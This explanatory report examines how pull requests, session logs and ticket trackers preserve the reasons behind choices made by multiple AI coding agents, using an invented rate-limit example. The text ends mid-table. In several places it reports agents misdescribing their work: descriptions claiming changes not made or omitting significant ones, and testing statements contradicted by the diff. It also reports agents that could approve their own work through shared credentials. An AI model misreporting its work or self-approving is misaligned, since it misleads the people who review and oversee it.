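# Decision records for software built by multiple AI agents, and what pull requests, tickets and databases can store

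## What is a decision record, and what is lost when coding agents hand over work?

A decision record is a lasting statement of what someone chose, why they chose it, which alternatives they rejected and who had the authority to choose. Software teams already write such records, such as architecture decision records, which are short documents about a system's large design choices. AI agents now draft a large share of new software, and an agent's reasons for a choice often exist only in the session where it made that choice.

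A coding agent is an AI model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use development tools. A person types an instruction, such as "fix the login error", and the model responds with a request to use a tool, perhaps to open a file. The program carries out the request and returns the result, the model chooses its next step, and this repeats until the agent stops. A session is one continuous run, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Its transcript is the stored sequence of prompts, replies, visible reasoning, tool calls and results.

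A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is its context window. The instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its commands all have to fit inside it. Atlassian, which sells the issue tracker Jira, says that as the window fills, an agent forgets a decision from ten minutes earlier or rewrites something that was already right. A larger window delays this problem but doesn't remove it, because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context. A new session starts without the contents of the old one, unless something outside the model has stored them.

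Developers therefore split large jobs among agents. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides work, assigns it to other agents and collects the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of a job, with its own context window. A handoff is the point where one agent's work passes to another agent or a person. "Agent-to-agent" development here means any arrangement in which one agent assigns, continues or reviews another's work, whether or not people also take part.

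The work itself is usually stored in Git, a version control program that keeps the history of a set of files. A commit is one saved set of changes. Samsonau (2026) explains in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* that a commit records the exact difference between the old and new text, who made the change and when, and a message about its purpose. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can work without disturbing the main version. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main version, and it includes a description, discussion, automated checks and approvals. A ticket is an entry in an issue tracker that describes a piece of work and includes its status and comments.

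Agents now both write and review pull requests. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, began with an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only agents it can detect, so the true share may be higher. The figure is a share of pull requests, not lines of code, and doesn't measure the quality of the software. Visible reviews by agents are less common. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by agents in data running to April 2026, and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. In most of those cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Their counts are lower bounds, and people may also have reviewed the same pull requests.

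### A rate limit on an orders service

In an invented example, an online shop runs an orders service, a program that other companies' software uses to place and look up orders. A faulty script at one of these client companies floods the service with requests. The engineer who owns the service opens a ticket for a rate limit, a cap on how many requests each client can send in a given time, but doesn't specify the number.

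An orchestrator takes the ticket and splits it among three workers. Worker A writes the limiter. It first tries a cap of 300 requests a minute, which would suit the largest client, and runs a load test, a trial with artificial traffic. The orders database times out, so Worker A rejects 300 and settles on 100. It notes in its session that the team could raise the cap once the planned larger database is running. Workers B and C both start on the error message for clients who exceed the limit, because the orchestrator gave them overlapping instructions. The orchestrator keeps B's version and discards C's. A reviewer agent finds that the tests pass and approves the pull request. The engineer glances at its description, "Add rate limiting to orders service", and merges the change.

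Six months later the largest client wants a higher limit, and a new engineer asks why it is 100 requests a minute. Suppose that only the merged code is left. The new engineer finds the number 100, the lines that enforce it, and a test confirming that the 101st request in a minute fails. The following has vanished:

- the flood of requests that led to the ticket;
- the cap of 300, and the load test that ruled it out;
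- worker A's remark about the larger database;
- the overlap between workers B and C, and C's discarded version;
- what the reviewer agent examined, and whether it considered the number at all;
- whether anyone with authority over the service agreed to 100.

In practice, Git would preserve a little more, because the commit message normally survives with the code, but it is doubtful how much that helps. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined commit messages in 277 records of changes to agent skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. The message gave the goal of the change in 76.2% of the records, a requirement behind it in 21.7%, and a necessity in 15.2%. By that measure, a typical message would be "Limit requests to protect the orders service", and the new engineer would learn nothing from it about the number 300.

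Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, calls this missing material the "Decision Shadow": the constraints, rejected alternatives and known weaknesses that shaped a change but were never recorded in the commit. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) gives an example close to the orders case. An engineer interrupts an agent and tells it not to retry failed deliveries after a fixed delay, because the retries would all hit the receiving system at once as it recovered. The agent changes the retry rule and the change is merged. Days later, someone asks why the system works this way instead of using a delivery queue. The code contains the new rule, but the engineer's warning is in the session. The paper proposes saving the session and linking it to the commit.

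### Five things a record may hold

"Keep a record" can mean several things, and a store that suits one of them may be useless for another.

| Content | What it covers | In the orders case |
|---|---|---|
| State | What is finished, what is open, and who is working on it | Limiter done; B and C both on the error message |
| Actions | What the agents did, in order | Worker A ran a load test at 300 and edited the limiter |
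| Choice | The option taken and the options rejected | 100 requests a minute, not 300 |
| Reason | The grounds for the choice | The database timed out at 300 |
| Authority | Who had the right to choose, and whether they did | The engineer owned the service but never discussed the number |

A decision record, as used here, holds a choice, its reason and its authority. The current state of the work and the full list of actions are usually stored elsewhere. State matters most while the work is going on and loses most of its value at the merge, while authority may not matter to anyone until something goes wrong. A complete list of actions can lack the reason for a choice if the agent never wrote it down, but a single sentence can give both the choice and the reason without listing any actions.

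Authority should have its own row because it can be lost even when the rest of a message survives. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a fixed restriction when one agent passes it to the next in different words. In one variation, a summary left an unresolved approval to someone later in the chain, which could turn a named duty into an optional check. A separate model, acting as auditor, found that information about the restriction had been lost in 28.3% of 120 such cases, and in none of the 120 cases where the restriction was passed on directly. In the orders case, "the engineer must approve the cap" would become "consider confirming the cap with the engineer", and a worker in a hurry could skip it.

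Approval at the end does not fix this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a change that passes its tests while a reviewer reads a compact summary of the edits. The available record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. The orders pull request has the same problem, with two approvals and no sign that either reviewer thought about the number.

Reasons have a different weakness, because an agent can write down only what it has noticed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents in test worlds whose rules often took more than one agent's run to work out. The early agents left observations they could not yet interpret out of their notes, so later agents could not combine those observations with their own. The paper recommends storing the full, unsummarised record outside the agents' context windows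 and letting the writer of each new summary consult it. If that result carries over to software, a decision record cannot wholly replace the list of actions. For example, Worker A might have seen one slow database query during its load test and left it out of its notes because it seemed unimportant, but that query might explain a failure a year later.

A record also differs from two kinds of storage that agents use while they work. Working memory is the contents of the context window and any notes the agent keeps for the task. A save point, or checkpoint, is a copy of unfinished work that lets an interrupted run resume, and the program may delete it once the run is over. A record is durable only if people can still retrieve it after the session, the agent and the tool that produced it are gone. Stetsenko makes a similar distinction between an agent's scratchpad and a project's institutional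 memory. Even a saved transcript may not be durable, since some tools delete old transcripts automatically. A save point after the load test would have let worker A recover from a crash that afternoon, but it would not help the new engineer.

### The uses claimed for a record, and the case against it

People who want such records expect five benefits. The first is that agents can resume interrupted work with less effort. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) found that agents given some account of a predecessor's work took 20–59% fewer steps, at the median, than agents given only the files, though the gains in tasks solved were smaller and depended on the model. A shared record of state can also prevent duplicate work, as when Atlassian's scheduling program marks a ticket "In Progress" before any agent starts on it. In *Lore*, Stetsenko expects a list of rejected alternatives to keep agents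 making later changes from repeating approaches already known to fail, but the paper is a proposal and reports no trial. A record may also help an investigator trace a defect to its origin, and Jarmak gives the example of a single planning error that caused four visible defects. Finally, a record of authority could establish who is responsible for a decision.

*Your agent sessions are more important than your Git history* argues for keeping more than Git already does, because the source code stores the result and Git stores what changed and when, but the reasons for the change can be lost as soon as the session ends.

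Many programmers are not convinced that an agent's session should be saved with the code. mandel_x asked an online forum *If AI writes code, should the session be part of the commit?* and drew 388 comments. Sceptics argue that working software is what counts. In their view, the code shows what the system does, the tests specify what it must do, and review catches mistakes before the merge. Nobody demands a log of a senior developer's thoughts, they say, and an agent's session is mostly false starts. If a reason matters, the agent can put it in a commit message or a document meant for readers. One commenter compromises by committing the project description and the plan along with the code.

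Samsonau's account of software history partly supports the sceptics. According to Samsonau, when somebody questions a decision, the existing history shows why the developers made it and what alternatives they considered. Samsonau's example is matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, whose tens of thousands of recorded changes let a reader reconstruct its design trade-offs. But that history spans nearly two decades, mostly before coding agents, and the people who built the library argued with one another in public. Worker A had no one to argue with, so it left no such record of its rejection of 300.

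Outdated reasoning can also mislead agents. Suppose the shop installed its larger database in the third month. An agent that read "300 requests a minute causes timeouts" would then defend a cap that was no longer justified, while an agent with no record might run a fresh load test and get the right answer. Proponents of records recognise this risk. KC and Budathoki told the successor agents in their experiment to treat handoff notes as historical evidence and to check the files before relying on them, and Stetsenko's design includes a command that searches for constraints that may be out of date.

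The new engineer could run another load test to find out whether 300 is safe today, but no test can show whether the service's owner ever agreed to 100, or what the larger database was supposed to change. Much of the disagreement is about how many decisions in a real project anyone can check again, and how many rest on a person's consent or on a circumstance that has since passed.

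## What does a pull request keep?

GitHub keeps a pull request's page after the merge, so the new engineer at the shop would normally have more than the merged code. The page can hold nearly everything that went missing in the orders example, but its contents depend on what the agents wrote and what people or GitHub have since removed.

### The fields, and who can change them

Some parts of a pull request can still be edited long after the merge. In the table, "write access" means permission to change the repository.

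| Field | What it establishes | Who can change it on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the author wrote about the change | The author and anyone with write access; readers can open earlier versions unless someone has deleted them |
| Commits | The steps the author submitted, with names, dates and messages | Anyone who can push to the branch, until the merge |
| Diff | The exact lines that differ | Nobody directly, since GitHub computes it from the commits |
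| Review comments | What reviewers raised, and about which lines | The commenter and anyone with write access; a deletion leaves a notice |
| Check results | Which automated tests ran on a commit, and whether they passed | The program that ran the check; GitHub deletes old results |
| Approvals | Which account approved, and when | People with sufficient access can dismiss one, and the timeline shows the dismissal |
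| Timeline | The order of pushes, reviews and the merge | GitHub writes it, and users cannot rewrite its events |

An approval identifies an account, but *Who Approved This?* (2026) points out that a logged approval command does not show who decided to issue it.

Squash merging combines all the commits of a pull request into one commit in the main version. The originals don't appear in the main history but stay on the pull request page, because GitHub keeps its own reference to the last of them. For the same reason, little is lost when someone deletes the branch after the merge. Force-pushing, which replaces the commits on a branch with different ones, loses more. The replaced commits disappear from the page's list, and GitHub may eventually delete them, though the timeline keeps a notice with the old and new identifiers.

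Suppose worker A had committed a cap of 300, tested it, and then committed 100. After a squash merge, the new engineer could still find the commit with 300 on the pull request page. If worker A had force-pushed a tidied commit history before the review, the page would list only the commit with 100.

Size limits are rarely a problem. In 2025, GitHub accepted about 65,000 characters in a description and could load up to 20,000 lines of a diff in the browser. Its time limits matter more. That year, GitHub kept check results for 400 days, but by default it deleted the detailed logs of GitHub Actions, its automation service, after 90 days. The new engineer, arriving after six months, would see that the tests had passed but couldn't read their output.

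GitLab calls a pull request a merge request. It allows roughly a million characters in a description and saves a new version of the diff at every push, so a reader can compare the code before and after a force-push. But a project's owner can delete a merge request, while GitHub's users can only close a pull request.

On both sites, only a pull request's commits are part of Git. An engineer who runs an ordinary `git clone` gets the main history without the description, comments, checks or approvals. Those records last only while the host keeps them, so the shop would lose them if it moved to another host without exporting its pull requests.

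### The case that a pull request is enough

People already read the pull request when they decide whether to merge, and it is attached to the code. Someone would have to write a separate record, link it and remember that it exists.

In *What My Pull Requests Look Like Now*, Richard (2026), a developer, expects people to read less and less of the code that agents write, and so to judge a change by its stated purpose, who made the decisions and the proof that it works. Each pull request from Richard's agents therefore opens with a line about who did what. The line records, for example, that the agent followed Richard's written plan or that Richard shaped the solution, and it ends with whether Richard has reviewed the code yet.

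The body of the description then includes evidence suited to the change. For a visual change, the agent supplies images of the same page before and after the change, at the same size and crop. For a bug, it supplies one input and its output before and after the fix. For a claimed speed-up, it supplies repeated measurements of the same workload. Richard reasons that developers used to skip this because it took too long, and an agent can do it in minutes.

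One of Richard's examples is a pull request that fixed Nuxi, an assistant on the website of the web framework Nuxt. Nuxi couldn't read long passages that users pasted. The description shows the old and new answers to the same question side by side. The old answer also reveals a second bug, a wrong label on the pasted error report, which a summary such as "Nuxi can read pastes now" would have hidden. Another pull request moved Nuxi to a different model. According to its description, the assistant became 2.6 times faster and 12 times cheaper at the same quality in a test on six typical questions. The description also includes the test's limits.

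Rules like these would fix most of the problem in the orders case. The description would include the load tests at 300 and 100 requests a minute and the database timeouts at 300, and its first line would record whether the engineer had reviewed the code. The format of a pull request already allows this.

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) found that developers value statements of purpose and explanations of the code for preserving the reasons behind a change. But in the 80,000 pull requests it analysed from 156 projects, the best predictor of acceptance and reviewer engagement was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. An author who only wants to get a change merged has little reason to write for someone reading the description months later.

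### Whether agents' descriptions match their changes

Much of the evidence comes from the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents produced in 116,211 GitHub repositories. For 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 stars, the dataset also includes comments, reviews, commits and related issues. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives the dataset's cut-off as 1 August 2025, so the data describes agents that are now more than a year old.

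Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, used 23,247 of these pull requests to test whether the description fits the code. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type term checks, for example, whether a pull request whose description mentions new tests changes test files. The task-type term compares the wording with the kind of job, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and found 406 such pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub's Copilot.

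They also read and classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests, against 80.0% of the rest. Reviewers may be catching bad descriptions, or many of the mismatches may have been abandoned drafts that nobody would have merged anyway. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which fits the second explanation.

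The 1.7% is a rough figure. When two annotators checked 600 pull requests by hand, they found that about a quarter of those flagged by the score were not clear mismatches, and that the score had missed 45% of the clear mismatches. More fundamentally, the score can't check whether a stated reason is true, because it has nothing to compare the reason with. A false reason, such as "We chose 100 because the largest client asked for it", would fit the rate-limit diff as well as the true one.

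Commit messages do worse on a stricter test. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* labelled the kinds of change in its 277 records twice, once from the commit messages alone and once with the changes visible. On average, the messages captured 63.4% of the labels assigned with the changes visible, and 59.8% of the kinds of change they asserted had no match in the code. Most messages stated goals too general to show what kind of change a developer had made, so some of these mismatches may come from vague wording rather than false claims. People, not agents, may have written many of the messages.

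Statements about testing need the same caution. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of whether agents' pull requests contain evidence of testing, warns that a fluent description does not prove that anyone verified the change. It audited 77 generated statements that a pull request added no test and found that 21 conflicted with a test file in the diff.

A pull request's diff can also record a reason in documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, found that 41.5% of the agents' pull requests they drew from AIDev changed documentation. Where the order was visible, agents edited code first 4.7 times as often as they edited documentation first. Documentation is therefore a plausible place for reasons, but the study counted changed files and did not examine whether the text explained a decision.

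### Whether agents can produce a usable commit history

A series of small commits can show how a change came together, but agents often return one large patch that mixes a new feature with repairs and tidying. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether agents can divide such a patch into sensible commits afterwards. Each of its 800 cases, drawn from 10 well-known Python projects, is a single diff that combines two to eight commits one developer made in close succession. The agent receives that diff and the code as it stood before, without the original commit messages or boundaries, and must sort the hunks (unbroken blocks of changed lines) into an ordered list of commits.

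Every method except random sorting produced commits that Git could apply in order at least 98.8% of the time. That test is easy to pass, since a single giant commit also passes. Lin and colleagues judged the grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often, across all pairs of hunks, the agent and the developer agree on keeping the pair together or apart, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

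| Method | Agreement with the developer's grouping |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 0.459 |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 0.425 |
| One commit per file (a simple rule) | 0.340 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 0.306 |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 0.288 |

Two of the four agents therefore did worse than a rule based only on file names. Typical errors were grouping unrelated edits in the same file and attaching a test to the nearest edit instead of the one it tested.

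Developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways, so the researchers added a check that doesn't rely on the original grouping. They undid each proposed commit separately and reran the tests. If the commits are well separated, a given test should fail when one particular commit is undone and not when any other is. In the 151 cases where this check was possible, 91.7% of the failures under GPT-5.4's grouping met that standard, against 92.2% under the developers' own, so the best agent's history was about as good as a person's for undoing one part of a change.

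Having an agent regroup the changes afterwards would not help the new engineer much, because it can only regroup lines that are in the final diff. If worker A tried 300 and then typed 100 over it, the final diff has no line with 300, and only a commit made at the time could have kept it.

### The session log behind the pull request

*Agent or Human?* (2026) tested ways to recognise agents' commits without a signature and concluded that later detection cannot recover a signature that someone has removed. It recommends that coding agents record their authorship when they commit.

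Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, is listed as the author of its commits, with the person who set the task as co-author. The agent also signs each commit, which according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) assures readers that the agent made it and that nobody has tampered with it. In March 2026 GitHub added a link to the session log in a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message that software can read. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes the link as permanent. But the trailer won't reach the main history if whoever squash-merges the work keeps only the title as the new message.

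In public repositories, anyone can read these logs on the Agents tab. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions and 75.6 million log entries from 40,565 public repositories. A task usually covers one branch and one pull request, and each further request from the developer starts another session.

A log is the transcript of a session. It shows which files the agent opened before editing, which commands it ran, and how it responded when a test failed. None of this appears in the pull request unless someone writes it there. The collection also includes sessions that failed or whose pull request nobody merged. Sessions with a log average 45.6 tool calls. Worker A's log would include the call that ran the load test at 300, with the database's timeout in the result.

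A quarter of the logged sessions lack the model's name. A session's entry also often omits the project's instruction file or the comment thread that prompted the request, though they may appear elsewhere in the log. Copilot accounted for at least 98.8% of the runs with a recorded agent, so the collection contains little evidence about other products. It also excludes private repositories and sessions on developers' own machines.

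It is not entirely clear that GitHub keeps the logs permanently. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* states that users can archive cloud sessions but not delete them, and gives no retention period. In *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, jorgebalderas (2025), an employee of GitHub's owner, Microsoft, writes that GitHub keeps the coding agent's session logs for the life of the account. GitHub keeps prompts from some other uses of Copilot for 28 days. The collection by Richards and colleagues is consistent with long retention, since it goes back to May 2025 and its averages imply that about 98% of the sessions still had a log in September 2026.

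Sessions on a developer's own machine, by contrast, are private unless the developer shares them, and GitHub lets users delete them. Whether worker A's load test is still on file could therefore depend on where the engineer chose to run worker A.

Copilot Chat can fetch the session logs behind a pull request and answer questions about what the agent changed and why, according to GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026). A general search of past sessions covers only those that the searcher started, so the new engineer would need to begin from the pull request or the commit. Some large customers can also copy session data, either through a continuous feed to their own systems, which includes data from developers' machines, or by downloading the last 48 hours, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The 48-hour limit applies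 to each download, not to how long GitHub keeps the logs. A company that started the feed before leaving GitHub would keep its own copy.

### What survives of the rate limit

Suppose the shop's pull request has the one-line description from the example, worker A made a single commit, and all the agents ran on GitHub's servers.

| Missing fact | On the pull request page | In GitHub's session logs |
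|---|---|---|
| The flood of requests | Only through a link to the ticket | Yes, if the ticket's text was in the prompt |
| The cap of 300 and the load test | No | Yes, in worker A's log |
| The remark about a larger database | No | Yes, if worker A wrote it down |
| The overlap between workers B and C | No, because C's version never reached a pull request | Perhaps, in the orchestrator's log |
| What the reviewer agent examined | Only its approval and any comments | Uncertain |
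| Whether the owner agreed to 100 | Only that the owner's account merged the change | Only if the owner discussed the number with an agent |

The reviewer's row is uncertain because GitHub has not treated reviews consistently. Richards and colleagues found 35,080 sessions that began with a request for a Copilot review between 24 November and 8 December 2025, and very few outside that period. They infer that GitHub recorded review requests as cloud sessions for only a short time.

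The new engineer can therefore find the reason for 100 by following the link from the commit and searching worker A's log for the load test. This works only if the engineer knows the log exists and the shop still has its GitHub account. Neither the page nor the logs can show whether the service's owner noticed the number.

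## Can tickets hold the record of work by many agents?

A ticket exists from the moment someone asks for the work, while a pull request usually appears once an agent has written some code. The ticket can also cover work that never reaches a pull request, such as worker C's discarded version of the error message. Some teams now run their agents from the issue tracker, so the ticket contains both the agent's instructions and its reports.

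### How Symphony runs agents from tickets

OpenAI's orchestrator, Symphony, assigns each open ticket in the issue tracker Linear to Codex, the company's coding agent. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, explain that most people on their team could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions at a time before they began to forget which session was doing what. The team built Symphony so that agents could take work from the tracker without anyone supervising each session.

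OpenAI published Symphony as a specification, which other teams can give to their own agents to turn into a working program. With the default settings, it works like this:

1. Every 30 seconds, Symphony asks Linear for tickets with the status "Todo" or "In Progress".
2. It sorts them by priority and then by age. It skips any ticket that already has an agent, and any "Todo" ticket that is waiting for another ticket.
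3. It creates a workspace for each remaining ticket, which is a folder for that ticket alone. At most ten agents run at once.
4. It builds a prompt from the ticket's text and `WORKFLOW.md`, a file of instructions in the team's repository, and starts a Codex session in the workspace.
5. When the agent finishes a turn, Symphony checks the ticket again. If the status is still active, the agent continues, for up to 20 turns before Symphony starts a new run.
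6. If Symphony receives no sign of activity from the agent for five minutes, it stops the agent and schedules a retry. The wait before retry *n* is 10 × 2^(*n*−1) seconds, up to five minutes.

The ticket's status therefore acts as a state machine, a set of named stages with rules about what happens in each. Symphony stops the agent when a ticket moves to "Human Review", "Done", "Cancelled" or "Duplicate". It keeps the workspace for "Human Review" and deletes it for the other three.

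Agents create tickets too. An engineer might ask an agent for a plan and, once happy with it, have the agent divide it into a tree of tickets with dependencies between them. In one such project, agents waited to upgrade React, a library for building interfaces, until they had moved the code to the build tool Vite. When an agent notices a problem outside its task, it files a follow-up ticket, which people can evaluate and schedule later.

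Kotliarskyi and colleagues separated the work from sessions and pull requests because they came to see both as means to an end. One ticket may lead to several pull requests in different repositories, while another may require only an investigation and lead to none. A record kept on pull requests would scatter the reasons for the first ticket's work across repositories and omit the investigation. A record kept by session could also be split, because an agent that crashes gets a new session for the same ticket.

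Some teams at OpenAI merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony. That figure measures output, not whether anyone could later reconstruct the agents' decisions from the tickets.

### What Symphony leaves to the tracker

Symphony keeps its list of running agents, claimed tickets and pending retries in memory. It doesn't need a database because after a restart it uses the tickets and remaining workspaces to determine what to do. Its logs link ticket numbers to session numbers, but the specification advises against logging large messages and lets each team choose where the logs go.

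Symphony itself mostly reads the tracker. The coding agents usually change the statuses, write the comments and attach the pull requests, so what a ticket records about a decision depends largely on the instructions in `WORKFLOW.md`. That file is in Git, so a team can recover the version an agent used. The rest of the prompt comes from the ticket, but someone may have edited its description since.

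An independent version of Symphony, *opensymphony 1.3.3*, includes detailed instructions of this kind. The agent keeps a single comment on the ticket, called the workpad, and updates it after each milestone. It has places for a plan, acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished work must meet), test results, notes and anything the agent found confusing. If the ticket includes a test plan, the agent must copy each requirement into the workpad as a compulsory checkbox. This should make agents less likely to treat a requirement as optional when work passes between them, although the agent doing the work ticks the boxes itself.

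Requests for help also go on the ticket, because the instructions forbid the agent to stop and ask in its session. If it lacks a tool or a permission, it writes in the workpad what is missing, why that blocks the work and what a person must do, and then moves the ticket to "Human Review". People can comment on the ticket with instructions, which the agent must follow. An engineer's warning about retries, if posted as a comment, would stay in the tracker instead of disappearing with a session.

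However, the agent may stop early only when it lacks access to something it needs, not when it doubts a design choice. Worker A would therefore pick 100 over 300 by itself, without posting a question about the number on the ticket.

### Jira as the system of record

Atlassian offers a way to run Symphony from Jira, with agents using Jira comments as a shared workpad. Atlassian argues that sessions and the isolated environments where agents run are temporary, while the ticket keeps together the purpose of the work, its status, progress comments, code reviews and follow-up tasks. Engineers can then read the ticket instead of watching every session live.

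Atlassian would benefit commercially if agents' work went through Jira, and it gives no measurements to support its argument. It recommends starting with tasks that have clear acceptance criteria and few risky dependencies. Agents have fewer choices to explain in such tasks, so good records of them would be weak evidence that tickets can hold the record of harder tasks.

### Agents that communicate only through issues

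CleverAgents, a system for building software with minimal human intervention, relies more heavily on the tracker. It uses Forgejo, a code-hosting program that teams run on their own servers. One orchestrator starts 18 supervisor agents, and most of these start short-lived workers, so 38 sessions run at once by default. The specification forbids agents from passing data directly to one another. Instead, they read and write issues, pull requests, comments and labels. If an agent crashes, its replacement can continue from what is in Forgejo. Each supervisor also opens tracking issues with a standard title prefix and a cycle number, partly as an audit trail.

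In practice, some communication bypasses the issues. About every five minutes, the orchestrator reads the latest messages in each supervisor's session, including the supervisor's reasoning, to see whether the supervisor is stuck. If a supervisor is waiting for an answer, the orchestrator replies in the session. Such a reply could settle an important choice, but it reaches Forgejo only if an agent copies it there.

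A smaller design uses GitHub Issues. *Tutti* describes a coordinator of the same name that reads the labels on each issue to find the stage of the work and the role that should take it next. An agent hands over its work by changing the labels. A researcher agent also writes notes in the project's `docs/` folder, and a product manager agent turns them into requirements. The developer chose GitHub Issues over building a database and dashboard because it already has a board, comments, history, permissions and a phone app. People and agents also see the same page, which makes problems easier to debug.

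Tutti posts the outcome of each agent's run to the issue and keeps the full logs on the developer's machine. If worker A ran under Tutti, the issue might show only that the limiter was finished, while the load test at 300 would be in a log on the developer's machine.

### What three trackers can hold

GitHub Issues, Jira and Linear can all hold a request, a status and free text. They also limit traffic through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to read and change tickets. The table shows how these designs use each tracker and the limits given in GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*, Atlassian's *Rate limiting* and Linear's *Rate limiting*.

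| | GitHub Issues | Jira | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Labels, in Tutti | Workflow statuses that the team configures | Workflow statuses, including custom ones such as "Human Review" |
| Dependencies | Tutti holds an issue back until the issues it depends on are done | A status for blocked work | Links of different types, such as "blocks" and "related" |
| Progress notes | Outcomes that Tutti posts on the issue | Comments as a shared workpad | One workpad comment that the agent edits |
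| API limit | 5,000 points an hour for each user, with a cost in points for each query | An hourly points quota for apps, and burst limits for API tokens | 2,500 requests an hour for each user with an API key |

Free text can hold data that the tracker has no field for. *Orchestrated PR Flow for Symphony + Pi*, a design for another variant of Symphony, puts a block of machine-readable data near the top of the workpad. The block includes the current phase, the number of rounds of rework, the branch, and the pull request's number and latest commit. These fields describe the state of the work, but a team could add others for the option chosen and the options rejected.

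The API limits are generous for a few agents. Linear counts all of a user's requests toward the same limit, even if they come from different API keys. Symphony's optional tool for changing tickets uses the orchestrator's credentials, so the agents' updates and the orchestrator's polling share that limit. Polling takes two requests every 30 seconds, one for new tickets and one for the status of running ones. That is 240 requests an hour, or about a tenth of the limit. Ten agents would each have 226 requests an hour left, or nearly four a minute.

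More frequent polling or more agents would use more of Linear's request allowance. *opensymphony* polls every five seconds, which would take 1,440 requests an hour at the same two requests a poll, or 58% of the allowance. If a system had 38 sessions, as CleverAgents does, and they all shared one Linear key, each session could make about one request a minute, or fewer if an orchestrator also polled. Linear also limits the total complexity of a user's queries to 3 million points an hour with an API key, so large queries can reach that limit before the request limit.

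Atlassian's *Evolving API rate limits* describes an hourly quota for Jira that all the customers of an app share, so one company's agents could in principle use capacity that another company's agents need. Atlassian expects the change to its rate limits to leave the vast majority of apps unaffected.

Hitting a limit can slow the work and leave gaps in the record. If Symphony fails to fetch new tickets, it tries again at the next poll. But if an agent's comment fails to post, the tool returns an error, and the comment is missing from the ticket unless the agent sends it again.

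Shared credentials also make it harder to tell who did what. Linear associates each request with the user whose key the program used, so if the agents use the engineer's key, their changes would appear under the engineer's account. In *opensymphony*, a person approves the work by moving the ticket from "Human Review" to "Merging", but the agents are merely instructed not to do this themselves. Symphony's Linear tool can send any change that its credentials allow, including this approval. A separate account for the agents would at least distinguish them from the engineer. CleverAgents uses one account for most of its agents and another for its reviewers, which separates those two groups but not the agents within them.

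### Overwritten notes and buried comments

If an agent posts a comment for every step, people's comments become hard to find. If it keeps updating a single comment instead, readers can recover the overwritten notes only if the tracker keeps old versions.

*opensymphony* tells agents to edit the workpad "liberally whenever reality changes". While a ticket waits for review, agents must poll without adding comments, and they may not rewrite the workpad just because a retry counter has gone up. These rules protect the comments that people write, which matters because those comments can contain instructions. The drawback of editing is that worker A's plan might change from "Set the cap to 300" to "Set the cap to 100", and the final version would not show that the number had changed.

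Symphony's example workflow can lose more than that. When a reviewer asks for changes, the agent closes the pull request, removes the workpad and starts again with a new one. This deletes the notes on an approach just after a reviewer has found fault with it, when they would be most useful to a later agent. *opensymphony* keeps the workpad and the pull request when the requested changes are minor.

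CleverAgents reduces the clutter by putting supervisors' reports in separate issues with their own label. People can filter these issues out, but anyone investigating a decision has to find the right one among reports from many cycles.

Even if nothing were overwritten, agents would have to decide which choices to record, because a ticket with a line for every tool call would be as hard to read as a transcript. The workpad's headings cover progress and test results but not rejected options. A team can change this by editing `WORKFLOW.md`. Kotliarskyi and colleagues mention that they could edit the same file to ask agents to attach a self-reflection to finished work. A heading such as "Options rejected, and why" would give worker A an obvious place to record the 300 cap, but the entry would still depend on what the agent noticed and chose to include.

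Another option is a tracker built for agents, such as Beads or grite, but the agents' work would then no longer appear in the tracker people already use.

### The rate-limit ticket after the merge

Suppose the shop runs Symphony with instructions like those in *opensymphony*. The engineer's ticket mentions the flood of requests, and the orchestrator turns the two overlapping requests for an error message into separate tickets. After the merge, the tracker might contain the following:

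| Part | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Add a rate limit, because a client's faulty script flooded the orders service | The engineer |
| Workpad: plan | Limiter with a cap of 100, and tests, all ticked | Worker A |
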